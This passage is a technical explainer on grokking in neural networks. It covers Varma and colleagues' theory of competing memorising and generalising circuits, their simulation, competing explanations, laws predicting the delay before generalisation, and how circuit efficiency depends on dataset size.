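Varma and colleagues then simulated training with two circuits, both lookup tables, and 113 possible answers. The generalising table gives the correct answer a logit of 1 and all other answers 0 on every input. The memorising table does the same on the training inputs, but on each test input it gives the 1 to a wrong answer. P is 1 for the generalising circuit and 2 for the memorising circuit, κ is 1.2, and the weight-decay constant α is 0.005. The exponent in the theorem is therefore 2.4/0.8 = 3, so the generalising circuit should end up 2³ = 8 times as strong as the memorising one.

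Minimising the loss formula above with these settings gives the following values, for each circuit alone and for the best combination of the two:

| State | w_gen | w_mem | Parameter norm | Training cross-entropy | Weight-decay penalty | Test cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising circuit alone | 0 | 7.4 | 10.6 | 0.066 | 0.282 | 7.48 |
| Generalising circuit alone | 8.7 | 0 | 6.1 | 0.018 | 0.093 | 0.018 |
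| Best mixture | 7.8 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 0.017 | 0.087 | 0.044 |

The memorising network has almost finished fitting its data, but its penalty is still more than four times its cross-entropy. Moving from this network to the best mixture lowers the total loss by about 0.24, and roughly four fifths of that reduction comes from a smaller penalty.

The best mixture also includes some of the memorising circuit, because a small amount of it adds little to the weight penalty. On the test inputs, this gives a wrong answer a logit of 1, compared with 7.8 for the right one. The wrong answer's logit is far too small to change any answers, but it raises the test loss to about two and a half times what the generalising circuit would achieve alone.

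To control the speed of learning, the team wrote each strength as the product of two factors and trained the factors. The gradient on one factor is proportional to the other, so a circuit grows slowly while both are small. The memorising circuit's factors start at 0 and 1, and the generalising circuit's at 0 and 0.005, which makes its first steps 200 times smaller for the same gradient on its strength. Varma and colleagues ran the simulation with all three ingredients and then without efficiency or slow learning:

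| Run | P_gen | P_mem | Generalising circuit's starting factors | Strengths predicted by the theorem (gen : mem) | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 | 2 | 0 and 0.005 | 8 : 1 | High at first, falls late |
| Generalising circuit less efficient | 4 | 2 | 0 and 0.005 | 1 : 8 | Stays high |
| Both circuits learned equally fast | 1 | 2 | 0 and 1 | 8 : 1 | Falls from the start, close to training loss |

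With all three ingredients, the generalising circuit began to grow noticeably at around step 2,500 and then took over from the memorising one, while the total norm fell. When the team made the generalising circuit less efficient than the memorising one, it never grew. Under the theorem, it would still have a ninth of the total strength, but the memorising circuit would have eight times as much, so the test answers would be wrong anyway. When both circuits learned equally fast, the test loss stayed close to the training loss and there was no grokking, even though that run has the same best solution as the one that grokked. In this model, efficiency determines where training ends, and the difference in learning speed causes the delay.

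These runs show that the three ingredients are enough to produce grokking in a simulation built to contain them. A transformer may still lack those ingredients, and something else could produce the same curves. Varma and colleagues present the model as a check on their reasoning, not a quantitative prediction of real training runs. They chose the learning speeds by hand, and the rule linking norm to logits comes from a simpler network than the ones that grok.

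The simulation also helps answer an objection in *When Data Falls Short* (2025), which describes networks that grokked modular arithmetic and ended training with a larger parameter norm than they started with. The paper concludes that grokking doesn't require a falling norm and presents this as evidence against efficiency. But efficiency compares two circuits that produce equal logits, so it doesn't require the norm to fall during training. In the simulation, both circuits start with a strength of zero, and the norm rises from zero to about 5.9, which is still less than the memorising solution's 10.6. The networks in *When Data Falls Short* also grokked without any weight decay, which is a harder problem for the theory. Varma and colleagues themselves call the reliance on weight decay the theory's biggest limitation.

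### What a circuit is in a real network

In the model, each circuit has its own norm, and the circuits interact only when their logits are added. Filan asked Varma what this corresponds to inside a network, and said he found it hard to picture. If the two circuits were separate parts of the network, Filan would expect them to interfere with each other before their outputs were added. If they were two complete settings of all the weights, the network could not simply mix them, because averaging two weight settings does not generally average their outputs.

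Varma agreed that the model is "completely unrealistic" in treating the circuits as independent, but defended it on the grounds that its predictions were accurate. He took the word "circuit" from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and colleagues, who use it for a subgraph of the network's computation, meaning some of its parts and the connections between them. He said that his team did not have a good picture of how the two circuits are implemented, but that the circuits definitely do not use separate sets of weights. Much of the parameter norm is in the same weights during memorisation and after generalisation, and the overlap is far greater than chance would produce. He thought this was probably because both circuits use some weights that happen to be large at the start of training.

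The model adds up the squared norms of the circuits, which is correct only if the circuits use different weights or their overlaps cancel out. If two circuits both require a certain weight to be 3, that weight adds 3² = 9 to the network's squared norm, but the model counts it twice and adds 18. If one circuit requires 3 and the other −3, the weight can't meet both requirements, and strengthening one circuit damages the other. Filan asked whether the circuits grow and shrink or "cannibalize" each other, and Varma thought it was closer to cannibalizing.

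Real circuits also change shape, whereas the model only scales each one by a single number. Varma said that a memorising circuit probably turns into other memorising circuits, with the norm distributed differently, and that several circuits of the same kind compete. He also pointed out that a network with spare neurons can strengthen a circuit with a smaller increase in norm by copying it than by enlarging its weights. In the model, this is true when κ is below 2. At κ = 1.2, doubling a circuit's output by enlarging its weights multiplies its squared norm by about 3.2, whereas adding a second copy only doubles it. But the model doesn't include neurons, so it can't be used to work out when a network would run out of them and copying would have to stop.

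Filan was also surprised that Varma and colleagues found large differences in efficiency between random starts. He said there can't be many ways to add two numbers modulo 113, and he expected gradient descent to find the most efficient one. Varma replied that networks can differ in which key frequencies they use, how many they use, and the relative strengths of those frequencies. He added that networks trained from different random starts often perform differently on other tasks too, so there is little reason to assume that training finds the best solution from any starting point. The theory therefore compares two groups of circuits that vary in efficiency within each group, although the theorem gives each circuit a single fixed P.

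The model differs most clearly from real networks in its test accuracy. In the simulation, every test input has the same logits, w_gen for the right answer and w_mem for one wrong answer. All the answers are wrong while w_mem is larger and right once w_gen exceeds it, so accuracy jumps from 0% to 100%, whereas real networks pass through values such as 50%. Varma told Filan that the theory breaks down here because the generalising circuit is more confident on some inputs than on others.

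Suppose the right answer's logit ranges evenly from 3 to 7 across the test pairs, while a wrong answer has a logit of 5 on all of them. The network then gets half the pairs right. If the wrong answer's logit falls to 2, the network gets them all right, even though the generalising circuit has not changed. This is why Varma thinks the cleanup described by Nanda and colleagues is needed for full accuracy. In a pizza network, the right answer's logit varies because it depends on how far apart the two numbers are. An exact clock would give the right answer the same logit on every pair, so in a clock network the spread must come from imperfections in the circuit or from the memorised part.

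Grokking can also be described in terms of the weight norm, without reference to circuits. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) cites work by Musat (2025) that describes grokking as norm minimisation on the zero-loss manifold, the set of all weight settings that fit the training data perfectly. On this view, a network first reaches the set and then moves within it towards smaller weights. This avoids the question of where one circuit ends and the other begins, but leaves open why the settings with the smallest norm should be the ones that generalise. Varma and colleagues use circuits to answer that question.

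### Earlier versions of the idea

The belief that small weights make a model simpler is much older than grokking. Varma mentioned to Filan a 1993 paper, by Geoffrey Hinton as he recalled, that derives the penalty on squared weights from the length of the shortest message that can describe the model. Researchers proposed only after 2021 that a preference for small weights could explain a late change in test accuracy.

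Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the efficiency paper, offered an explanation soon after the discovery of grokking, in a summary of the work of Power and colleagues. He suggested that a function that memorises perfectly is very complicated, so training only approximates one and gives the correct answers a probability of, say, 0.95. The true rule is simpler, so training can easily raise that probability to 0.99. In his account, gradient descent quickly finds a memorising function, then wanders more or less at random until it finds the rule. The model's confidence soon rises, and training stays with the rule.

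Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, disagreed with nearly every step. He thought that memorising was easy for a network, since it only has to recognise an input and look up the stored answer. In his view, general circuits come to dominate because they predict more of the training examples correctly, so training reinforces them more often. Only one example reinforces a circuit that stores a single answer, and updates for the others tend to degrade it. He expected these narrow circuits to merge gradually into broader ones until a single circuit covered the whole task.

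Pope supported this with the training curves. Power and colleagues' plots use a logarithmic scale for the steps, which makes the rise in test accuracy look fast. He read the rise as lasting from about step 30,000 to step 800,000, or around three quarters of the run. In another group's replication, he also found that the test loss began to fall at about step 13,000, while the lowest values of the training loss stayed flat until about step 23,000. He concluded that the cause of the generalisation did not work by reducing the training loss, at least at first. Shah replied that this was important evidence and that his own explanation did not predict it. Efficiency could explain this if that run used weight decay, because a falling weight norm can lower the total loss while the training cross-entropy stays the same.

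In the comments, Shah proposed a test. If grokking was slow only because the gradients had become tiny, a much higher learning rate (the size of each update) should speed it up once it had begun. Tom Lieberum tried this on several tasks. On modular addition, multiplying the learning rate by 10 shortened the remaining stage from about 1,700 steps to 150, but multiplying it by 100 ruined the accuracy. On permutations, no increase helped. On modular division, a fivefold increase worked well from the start of training but destroyed the progress when he introduced it midway. Pope's runs were also inconsistent, with the network generalising sooner at 50 times the learning rate but never at 10 times. Shah eventually agreed that one can't simply multiply the learning rate by ten once grokking starts, and counted this as evidence against his explanation.

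The efficiency explanation keeps two parts of Shah's early version. Memorising still produces less confident answers than generalising does for a given parameter norm, which replaces the earlier, more general notion of complexity. The explanation also still requires that the task have only two kinds of solution, with no intermediate ones. Shah had told Pope that this might be why grokking turned up in abstract mathematics, where a network can't improve by combining a few narrow circuits into a slightly broader one. The explanation drops the random wandering in Shah's version because Nanda and colleagues found that the generalising circuit grows steadily from early in training, which is closer to what Pope had thought.

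By early 2023 several groups had linked grokking to weight decay. Nanda and colleagues found that networks with less weight decay took much longer to grok. Varma and colleagues credit an appendix to that paper with the view that grokking happens because the generalising solution is simpler, and describe their own theory as a specific version of that view. Chughtai and colleagues came closer to the idea of efficiency, writing that the generalising circuit "has lower weight at comparable performance", so weight decay pushes the network to discard what it has memorised. In their networks the sum of the squared weights peaked at the end of memorisation. Neither Nanda's group nor Chughtai's turned the idea into a model of two competing circuits or used it to predict a new phenomenon.

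The nearest forerunner, by Varma and colleagues' own account, is the work of Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*. They describe a network as a collection of patterns that it learns at different speeds. The probability that pattern i classifies a training example correctly at step t follows an S-shaped curve:

$$p_i(t) = \frac{\gamma_i}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i (t - b_i)}}$$

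Here γ_i is the largest share of examples the pattern can get right, b_i is the step at which it improves fastest, and α_i, which is unrelated to weight decay, sets how steep the rise is. The network gets a training example right if at least one pattern does. Each pattern also has a score from 0 to 1 for how well it generalises. To produce grokking, Davies and colleagues combine a fairly fast pattern that generalises badly with a slow one that generalises well. They mark the slow one as "preferred", which means the network uses it on every example it gets right. Adding a fast heuristic that generalises moderately well makes the same model produce double descent.

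They also found such a rule of thumb in the division task. Their network learned early that zero divided by anything is zero, which raised its test accuracy slightly above chance before overfitting lowered it again. Because they expected larger networks to behave like networks trained for longer, they also trained transformers of different widths on division modulo 97, each for 400,000 steps. Test accuracy rose only at larger widths than training accuracy did, so the delay also appears when model size is varied instead of training time.

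These are the same three ingredients: a pattern that generalises, that the network learns slowly, and that training eventually favours. But Davies and colleagues had to specify by hand that the slow pattern was preferred, and they attributed the preference to the network's "inductive biases", a general term for whatever leads training to one solution when several fit the data. They only speculated that weight decay hinders memorisation. Researchers can measure parameter norm, unlike an unspecified bias. Parameter norm also explains why the preference could reverse, because a memorising circuit with very few answers to store might need less norm than one that computes the rule. Varma and colleagues derived their new predictions from that possibility.

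Later work builds on both parts of this explanation. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) applies the competition between memorising and generalising circuits to double descent and to abilities that appear only in larger language models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses the difference in learning speed to predict which combinations of model size and modulus will delay generalisation.

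## Why the generalising circuit is learned late

In the efficiency explanation, test accuracy rises late only because the generalising circuit develops more slowly than the memorising one. Varma and colleagues assume this difference in speed and set it by hand in their simulation. They list its cause as an open question, and Varma told Filan that this part of the story was "very much left unexplained".

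The delay has two stages. First the generalising circuit forms, and then training removes the memorised answers that mask it. Most of the proposed causes concern only one of these stages.

### Circuits made of several parts

Varma told Filan that a generalising circuit is learned late because it needs several parts that are useful only together, whereas a memorising circuit needs few parts to work. This explanation comes from a blog post by Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris. In the clock algorithm, for example, the embeddings must place the numbers on a circle, the middle layers must combine the waves, and the output weights must read the result at the same frequency. Until all of these exist, improving one hardly changes the network's output, so gradient descent improves it only slowly.

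The simplest model of such a circuit is the one that Varma and colleagues used in their simulation, where the strength w is the product of two factors, u and v. Let g be the pull of the training loss on the circuit, meaning how much the loss falls for each extra unit of strength. Then each factor grows at a rate set by the other:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = g\,v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = g\,u$$

While both factors are small, neither moves much. As one grows it speeds up the other, and growth feeds on itself until the loss has little left to gain or weight decay balances the pull. The strength therefore follows an S-curve, with a long flat start, a steep climb and a levelling off. If the factors start at 0 and s, the solution is

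$$w = \frac{s^2}{2}\sinh(2G)$$

where G is the pull added up over time, and sinh is a function that soon becomes almost exactly exponential.

With the simulation's values of s, 1 for the memorising circuit and 0.005 for the generalising one, the generalising circuit's strength at first grows 40,000 times more slowly. A factor of 200 comes from the weaker first gradient, and another 200 from multiplying the two factors together. Leaving weight decay aside, the formula gives the accumulated pull that each circuit needs to reach a given strength:

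| Strength reached | Memorising circuit (s = 1) | Generalising circuit (s = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 6.0 |
| 7.4 | 1.7 | 7.0 |

The generalising circuit uses more than half of the total before it reaches a strength of 0.01, then climbs from 1 to 7.4 in the last seventh. Under a constant pull it would take only about four times as long as the memorising circuit, a short delay by the standards of grokking. But the pull weakens, because the memorising circuit fits the data first and removes most of the gradient that would have built the generalising one. The pull falls from 0.99 per unit of strength at the start of training to 0.064 once the memorising circuit has reached 7.4, where it settles in the simulation if it is alone. At that point the network gives the right training answers a probability of 94%.

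A memorising circuit also runs through several layers, but Varma thinks it avoids this problem because a random network already contains most of it. Different inputs produce different activity even before training, so training only has to attach the right answer to each, which it can do one example at a time. Filan compared this to evolution, where a structure that helps on its own appears more easily than two structures that each need the other.

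The model also needs a nonzero start, because if both factors were exactly zero, neither would ever change. Varma called it an open question why real networks have any initial gradient towards the generalising circuit. The most plausible idea he had heard was lottery tickets: a network's random initial weights already contain very weak versions of its final circuits. This fits the observation that a network's key frequencies are usually the ones that were strongest in its initial weights. The idea doesn't determine how weak those first versions are, so the starting value of 0.005 remains a free choice. This choice has a fairly small effect, since a start ten times weaker raises the accumulated pull needed by only about a third.

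### Large initial weights

In *Omnigrok* (2022), Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark induced grokking on non-algorithmic tasks, including image recognition, by starting networks with unusually large weights. In Varma and colleagues' summary, such a network memorises quickly, and regularisation then takes a long time to reduce its parameter norm to a "Goldilocks zone" where it generalises. They consider this consistent with their own theory, because efficient generalising circuits probably exist for those tasks too, and the large weights make these circuits slow to learn when they otherwise would not be. They expect the slow learning in modular addition to have a different cause.

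*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) interprets the same experiments differently, arguing that large weights make the network fit its data with its initial features and that weight decay later pushes it to learn new ones.

The optimiser may lengthen this delay. Adam, on which AdamW is based, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. At a learning rate of 0.001, one step can change a weight of 0.1 by about 1%, but a weight of 0.8 by only about 0.1%. A network that starts with larger weights therefore takes longer to rearrange them. The same division should help later, when the network has fitted its data and the gradients are tiny, because it scales them back up.

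Too much weight decay can also prevent grokking. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks of only 12,000 parameters on addition modulo 10. The share of runs that grokked was 20% without weight decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. The paper matches this rise and fall to *Omnigrok*, in which too much regularisation destroys learning altogether. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* likewise found grokking only within a narrow range of strengths. In one set-up, weight decay seems to have been too strong for the network even to memorise the training data.

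If generalisation depends on reaching a certain zone, the norm should be similar whenever a network groks. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found this across learning rates but not across weight decay strengths. At a weight decay of 3, networks grokked at norms of 48.9, 48.7 and 49.1 across a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time they took varied sevenfold. But the norm at grokking rose to about 55 at a weight decay of 1 and 63 at 0.3, and it was also higher for larger moduli. A fixed boundary between memorising and generalising solutions should not move with weight decay. The paper notes that the shift fits an equilibrium norm, the level at which weight decay and the training loss balance. These networks may therefore grok as their norm settles, whatever its value.

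### Laws for the length of the delay

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had no general way to predict when the transition would happen. Several papers from 2026 propose formulas for its timing.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, start from the way weight decay works in AdamW. At every step it multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. With nothing to oppose it, the norm would shrink exponentially. They treat the delay as the time this shrinking needs to take the network from the norm of the memorising solution to that of the generalising one:

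$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} = \Theta\left(\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{eff}}}\,\log\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{post}}\rVert^2}\right)$$

The symbol Θ means the delay equals the quantity in brackets up to constant factors. The contraction rate γ_eff is ηλ for ordinary gradient descent and at least that for AdamW. Halving either the learning rate or the weight decay should therefore double the delay, while the delay depends only logarithmically on the two norms. In the experiments the squared norm fell by a factor of 7.5 to 28.5. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the law then gives a delay of about 2,000 to 3,400 steps, up to constant factors. The run that Varma and colleagues followed used those settings and generalised well by step 6,000, which is the same order of magnitude.

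The team tested the law on 293 runs of modular addition, modular multiplication and sparse parity, a task in which the label depends on whether the number of 1s among a few hidden bits is odd or even. The inverse relation fitted well for weight decay (R² = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit) and for the learning rate (0.92), and the delay's correlation with the logarithm of the norm ratio was 0.91. In all 15 sparse parity runs, the norm grew after memorisation instead of falling, and there was no delay, as the theory requires in that case. Other researchers have seen grokking on sparse parity with different networks, so this result comes from the set-up rather than the task. A method based on the law, applied at the moment of memorisation, predicted the delay with an average error of 34.6%.

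The proof assumes that the network behaves like a linear function of its weights once it has memorised. This formally requires a width far above 2,000, but the networks had a width of 128. Truong and colleagues respond that an exponential curve fits the shrinking norm almost perfectly in every run. That fit supports their account of the norm, but it doesn't show that the norm controls when the circuit is ready.

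Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, asks which part of the shrinking matters for generalisation. Consider a model with two weights that computes θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and a training set in which x₂ is always zero. The training loss determines θ₁ but does not depend on θ₂, so fitting the data leaves θ₂ at its random starting value. That value produces errors on test inputs where x₂ is not zero. Only weight decay acts on θ₂, so these errors fade slowly while the training predictions stay the same. In a larger model, some directions in weight space likewise change the answers on other inputs but not on the training set. Kim calls the set of all such directions the grokking subspace.

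For models that are linear in their weights, trained with squared loss and momentum, Kim derives the number of steps that this fading takes:

$$k \approx \frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{\text{initial size of the unwanted part}}{\text{size at which it is harmless}}$$

Momentum carries a fraction β of each step over into the next. In the two-weight example with x₁ = 1, β = 0.9, and a learning rate and weight decay of 0.01 each, reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 90 steps for θ₁ and about 4,600 for θ₂. These figures assume that the weight penalty is part of the loss. If the optimiser instead shrinks the weights directly, momentum doesn't speed up the decay, and reducing the error in θ₂ takes ten times as long.

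In an artificial model where every quantity can be computed, Kim enlarged the unwanted part without changing any training prediction, and the delay lengthened by the predicted logarithmic amount. This shows that the mechanism causes the delay in that model. In a modular addition experiment, the delay was proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with a measured exponent of 1.01. Kim acknowledges that the slow time scale of 1/λ was already known. For example, *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) derived it for a solvable linear model. Kim also says that the theory does not cover grokking without weight decay, the learning of new features, the abruptness of the rise in test accuracy, or optimisers such as Adam.

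Other experiments suggest that learning rate and weight decay determine only part of the delay. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* trained transformers on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, also at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. The delays ranged from 30,000 to 76,000 steps and averaged 50,800, roughly 15 to 25 times the scale that Truong and colleagues' law suggests. Weight decay alone would shrink the weights by a factor of about ten trillion in 30,000 steps at that rate, so something else must have taken up most of the time. In a simpler two-layer network, four random starts with identical settings gave delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and a fifth did not grok within 400,000. Both laws depend on the logarithm of the ratio of the norms, so a delay ten times as long would require raising that ratio to the tenth power.

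The same study changed the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. At a fixed learning rate and weight decay, switching from ReLU to the smoother GELU cut the average delay from 196,800 steps to 45,600. The activation function doesn't directly affect how fast weight decay shrinks the weights, but it can plausibly affect how easily a network builds a circuit. So weight decay probably determines how fast the cleanup happens, while the time needed to build the circuit is separate and varies much more.

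### Delays without weight decay

A model can generalise late even when nothing shrinks its weights. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, study a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Its weights set the boundary's direction, and the bias, a single extra number, shifts it sideways. Late in training, only the training examples nearest the boundary still have any influence. If most of them belong to one class, they push the boundary off centre. The shift becomes harmless only as the weights grow large relative to the bias, which takes a very long time because they grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. The delay depends on which examples lie near the boundary, and only indirectly on how many examples there are.

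The effect is real but occurs only under limited conditions. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) describes a related analysis by Das and colleagues, in which this kind of classifier does not usually grok on ordinary test data but does when many of the test examples lie close to the decision boundary. Modular addition has no obvious counterpart to this bias in the test data.

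Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, come closer to the competition between circuits. Each of their inputs has one core feature, which always reveals the label but is very faint, and d nuisance features, which are pure noise. The model is

$$f(x) = u\,v\,x_{\text{core}} + w\cdot z$$

where z stands for the nuisance features and w for their weights. The core feature's weight is a product of two factors, as in the multi-component model above. Training first exploits chance correlations between the noise and the labels, which can already give high training accuracy. The product uv then grows along an S-curve and takes over. The delay comes from the faintness of the core feature, so it appears without weight decay. Too much weight decay prevents the core feature from ever taking over, which resembles the upper limit on weight decay in the network experiments.

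### The steep rise at small datasets

The hardest observation for all these accounts to explain is how fast the delay grows as the training set shrinks. Varma and colleagues describe the growth as faster than exponential. Kim's rate contains no term for the amount of data, so changing that amount can affect only the size and dimensions of the unwanted part. In Truong and colleagues' formula, the amount of data could affect the delay through the memorising norm. But if storing more answers takes a larger norm, as the efficiency theory holds, more data would make the delay slightly longer, whereas in experiments it makes the delay shorter.

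The two-circuit simulation predicts the direction of the effect correctly, but not its size. A memorising circuit with fewer answers to store needs less norm, so it settles at a higher logit and leaves less for the generalising circuit to gain. If the memorising circuit becomes as efficient as the generalising one, the remaining pull drops from 0.064 to about 0.018. The generalising circuit would then grow about three and a half times more slowly, which is far too small a slowdown to explain the measured curves.

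In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the delay before generalisation does rise very steeply as the training set shrinks. The time needed to learn the core feature is proportional to 1/(εq), where ε is the strength of that feature and q is the share of the variation in the labels that the noise cannot account for. With n training examples and d noise features, q is about 1 − d/n. If there are 360 noise features, cutting the training set from 720 examples to 400 makes learning about five times slower, and cutting it from 400 to 364 slows it another ninefold. The delay becomes infinite at about 360 examples, so it rises faster than any exponential as the training set shrinks towards that size. Close to this limit, the noise weights also take longer to settle, which delays generalisation further.

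However, this model is difficult to apply to modular addition. Once there are at least as many noise features as examples, the noise can fit every training label, and if the core feature is faint, the model never generalises. Power and colleagues showed, by shuffling the answers, that the transformers that grok can also fit every training label without the rule, yet they do generalise. So the model shows how a steep rise could happen, but the rise seen in transformers is still unexplained.

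### Methods that shorten the delay

If the delay has a particular cause, removing that cause should shorten it. The best-known attempt is Grokfast, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024. As Leon describes it, the method treats each weight's gradient as a signal over time, in which fast fluctuations are supposed to drive overfitting and slow changes to drive generalisation. Grokfast filters out the fluctuations by keeping a moving average of recent gradients, then adds an amplified copy of that average to the current gradient. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* reports a speed-up of more than fifty times. Leon reports that the method greatly reduces the delay on modular multiplication and improves training on images, text and graphs.

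Grokfast's success is evidence that a weak but steady force leads the network towards the general solution, since a moving average can only amplify a force that points the same way for many steps. If the network found the rule by wandering at random, there would be no such direction to amplify. A higher learning rate enlarges the fluctuations as well as the steady force, and these fluctuations can destabilise training. This may explain why Tom Lieberum's earlier attempts to speed up grokking with a higher learning rate worked only on some tasks and within limits. Grokfast's success does not show what the force is, though, because the gradient that builds the generalising circuit and the pull of a weight penalty in the loss both change slowly.

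Slowly shrinking the weights is one route to generalisation, but training can reach it faster by other methods. One method removes the part of each gradient that points along the weights and so only rescales them. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* reports that this makes generalisation dramatically faster, which suggests that scaling up the logits of a memorised solution delays generalisation. Another is an optimiser by Zhang and colleagues (2025), designed to find solutions that occupy a larger share of the space of possible weights. According to Leon, it largely removes the delay without explicitly constraining the norm.

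Leon's own experiments changed the network instead of the optimiser. He added seven mechanisms modelled on the brain to a simple network and removed them in turn, using sparse parity and a task with deliberately mislabelled examples. Homeostasis, which regulates how active each neuron is, helped most, followed by pruning connections during training. Both affect which neurons and connections the network uses, so the results fit the view that much of the delay comes from assembling the right circuit. But neither task was modular addition, for which researchers know the finished circuit's structure and could check whether it forms sooner.

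## How efficiency depends on the size of the training set

In their simulation, Varma and colleagues assigned the generalising circuit the smaller parameter norm. They expect the same in a real network because a memorising circuit needs more norm for each additional answer it stores, whereas a circuit that computes the rule needs the same norm however large the training set is.

### The cost of one more example

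Suppose we train one network with weight decay on D examples and another on the same examples plus one more. Varma and colleagues argue that the second network can't be more efficient than the first. If it were, it would fit the original D examples about as well with a smaller norm. Its total loss on those examples would then be lower, so training on them alone should have produced it.

The argument can also be put in terms of a minimum. Let N_m(𝒟) be the smallest norm with which a network can score the right answer at least m above every other answer, on every example in the training set 𝒟. Any network that does this on the larger set also does it on the smaller one, so

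$$N_m(\mathcal{D}) \le N_m(\mathcal{D} \cup \{(x, y^*)\})$$

If the first network already gets the new example right, the cross-entropy hardly changes and the same weights are still the best. Otherwise, the cross-entropy rises sharply, and the network needs extra norm to bring it down again. A generalising circuit needs no extra norm because it gets every new example right, while a memorising circuit needs more for almost every new example because it gets an unseen pair right only by luck.

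This reasoning assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest total loss, which it doesn't always do. Varma and colleagues found that, on small training sets, networks starting from a solution that already generalized ended with a lower training loss than networks starting from random weights. They therefore claim only that, on average, efficiency doesn't rise as the training set grows.

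### The critical dataset size

With fewer than about five examples, storing the answers should take less norm than building the trigonometric algorithm. As the training set grows, memorising becomes more expensive and the rule does not. At some point the two cost the same, and Varma and colleagues call this the critical dataset size, D_crit:

$$P_{\text{mem}}(D_{\text{crit}}) = P_{\text{gen}}$$

The network should grok when the training set is much larger than D_crit, because the generalising circuit is then more efficient than the memorising one, but not when the set is much smaller, where the reverse is true. A task may have too few possible inputs to reach D_crit. For example, addition modulo 5 has only 25 input pairs, and storing all of them might take less norm than computing the rule.

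Suppose each stored answer adds the same amount to the squared norm, so that P_mem grows with the square root of D, and suppose D_crit is 1,000. With 4,000 examples, the memorising circuit then needs twice the norm of the generalising one, as in the simulation, and with 250 examples it needs half.

Varma and colleagues predict that D_crit does not depend on the strength of weight decay. Doubling the constant α doubles the penalty on both circuits, which favours smaller logits but doesn't change which circuit produces a given logit with the smaller penalty. In the simulation, doubling α lowers the combined strength of the two circuits at the best solution from about 8.8 to 8.2, but the ratio between them stays at 8 to 1. The delay does depend on weight decay, because stronger decay removes the memorised solution faster.

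The prediction applies only to the solution with the lowest loss, which a network may not reach. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* reports that delayed generalisation depends on a boundary in learning rate and weight decay.

### Measuring the two circuits

To test the argument, Varma and colleagues needed networks that contained only one of the circuits. For memorising networks, they gave the training examples completely random answers, which leaves no rule to find, and attributed the whole parameter norm to memorisation. For generalising networks, they trained on large parts of the addition table and checked that more than 95% of the norm of the logits came from the trigonometric part. (If that figure compares lengths, the rest can still hold almost 10% of the squared total, so these networks were not necessarily pure.)

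The training runs differed in random seed, training set size and weight decay strength. Varying the weight decay was a way to produce networks with larger or smaller parameter norms. Each run gave three numbers: the logit of the correct answer, the parameter norm and the number of training examples.

The team then sorted the runs into six groups by logit and plotted norm against dataset size for each group. They call these lines isologit curves, and every point on one curve has roughly the same logit. If a curve rises, the network needs more norm to give equally confident answers as the training set grows, so its efficiency is falling, while a flat curve means that efficiency doesn't depend on the amount of data.

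The curves rose for the memorising networks and were flat for the generalising ones, as the theory predicts. The memorising networks' norms also covered a much wider range, and at the extreme some of these networks were more efficient than the generalising ones, which is direct evidence that the order of efficiency can reverse. The flat curves are weaker evidence about small training sets, because the generalising networks were all trained on large ones.

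Among generalising networks with the same seed and dataset size but different weight decay, a larger norm gave a larger logit, as the theory predicts. This relationship doesn't appear when all the generalising networks are plotted together, which seems to contradict the theory. Varma and colleagues attribute this to differences between seeds, because some seeds lead to circuits that need much more norm than others.

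The team also examined networks that contained both circuits. They started from a network that had learned the full table and trained it further on subsets of different sizes. At a given parameter norm, the ratio of the generalising circuit's correct logit to the memorising circuit's rose steadily across six orders of magnitude as the dataset grew. The direction of the change supports the theory, but its size is hard to interpret. The ratio becomes very large when the memorising logit is close to zero, and the method of splitting the logits tends to underestimate that logit.

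*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) found a similar contrast in image recognition. It compared networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, with either true or random labels. Several norm-based measures of complexity were higher for the networks trained on random labels, and the gap widened as the training set grew. The paper gave much the same explanation, that "every extra example requires new capacity" when its label is random.

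However, flat curves may be peculiar to tasks with an exact rule. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) reports that the norm-based quantities in many theoretical bounds on test error grow with the size of the training set, and that with small batches they grow fast enough to make the bounds worse as data are added. A network that has learned addition already answers new sums correctly with full confidence, but a photograph classifier can usually still learn something from a new photograph. It may therefore need a larger norm to fit more data, even if it generalises well.

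### Seeds, random labels and the power law

The variation between seeds makes D_crit less definite than the equation implies. Varma and colleagues' estimates of it differ by a factor of about two. A network trained from random weights reached a test accuracy of about 70% with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that had first learned the full table ended at the same accuracy after further training on only 800 to 1,000. The team concludes that D_crit is "an oversimplified concept", because the initial weights and the course of training, as well as the amount of data, affect which circuits a network finds.

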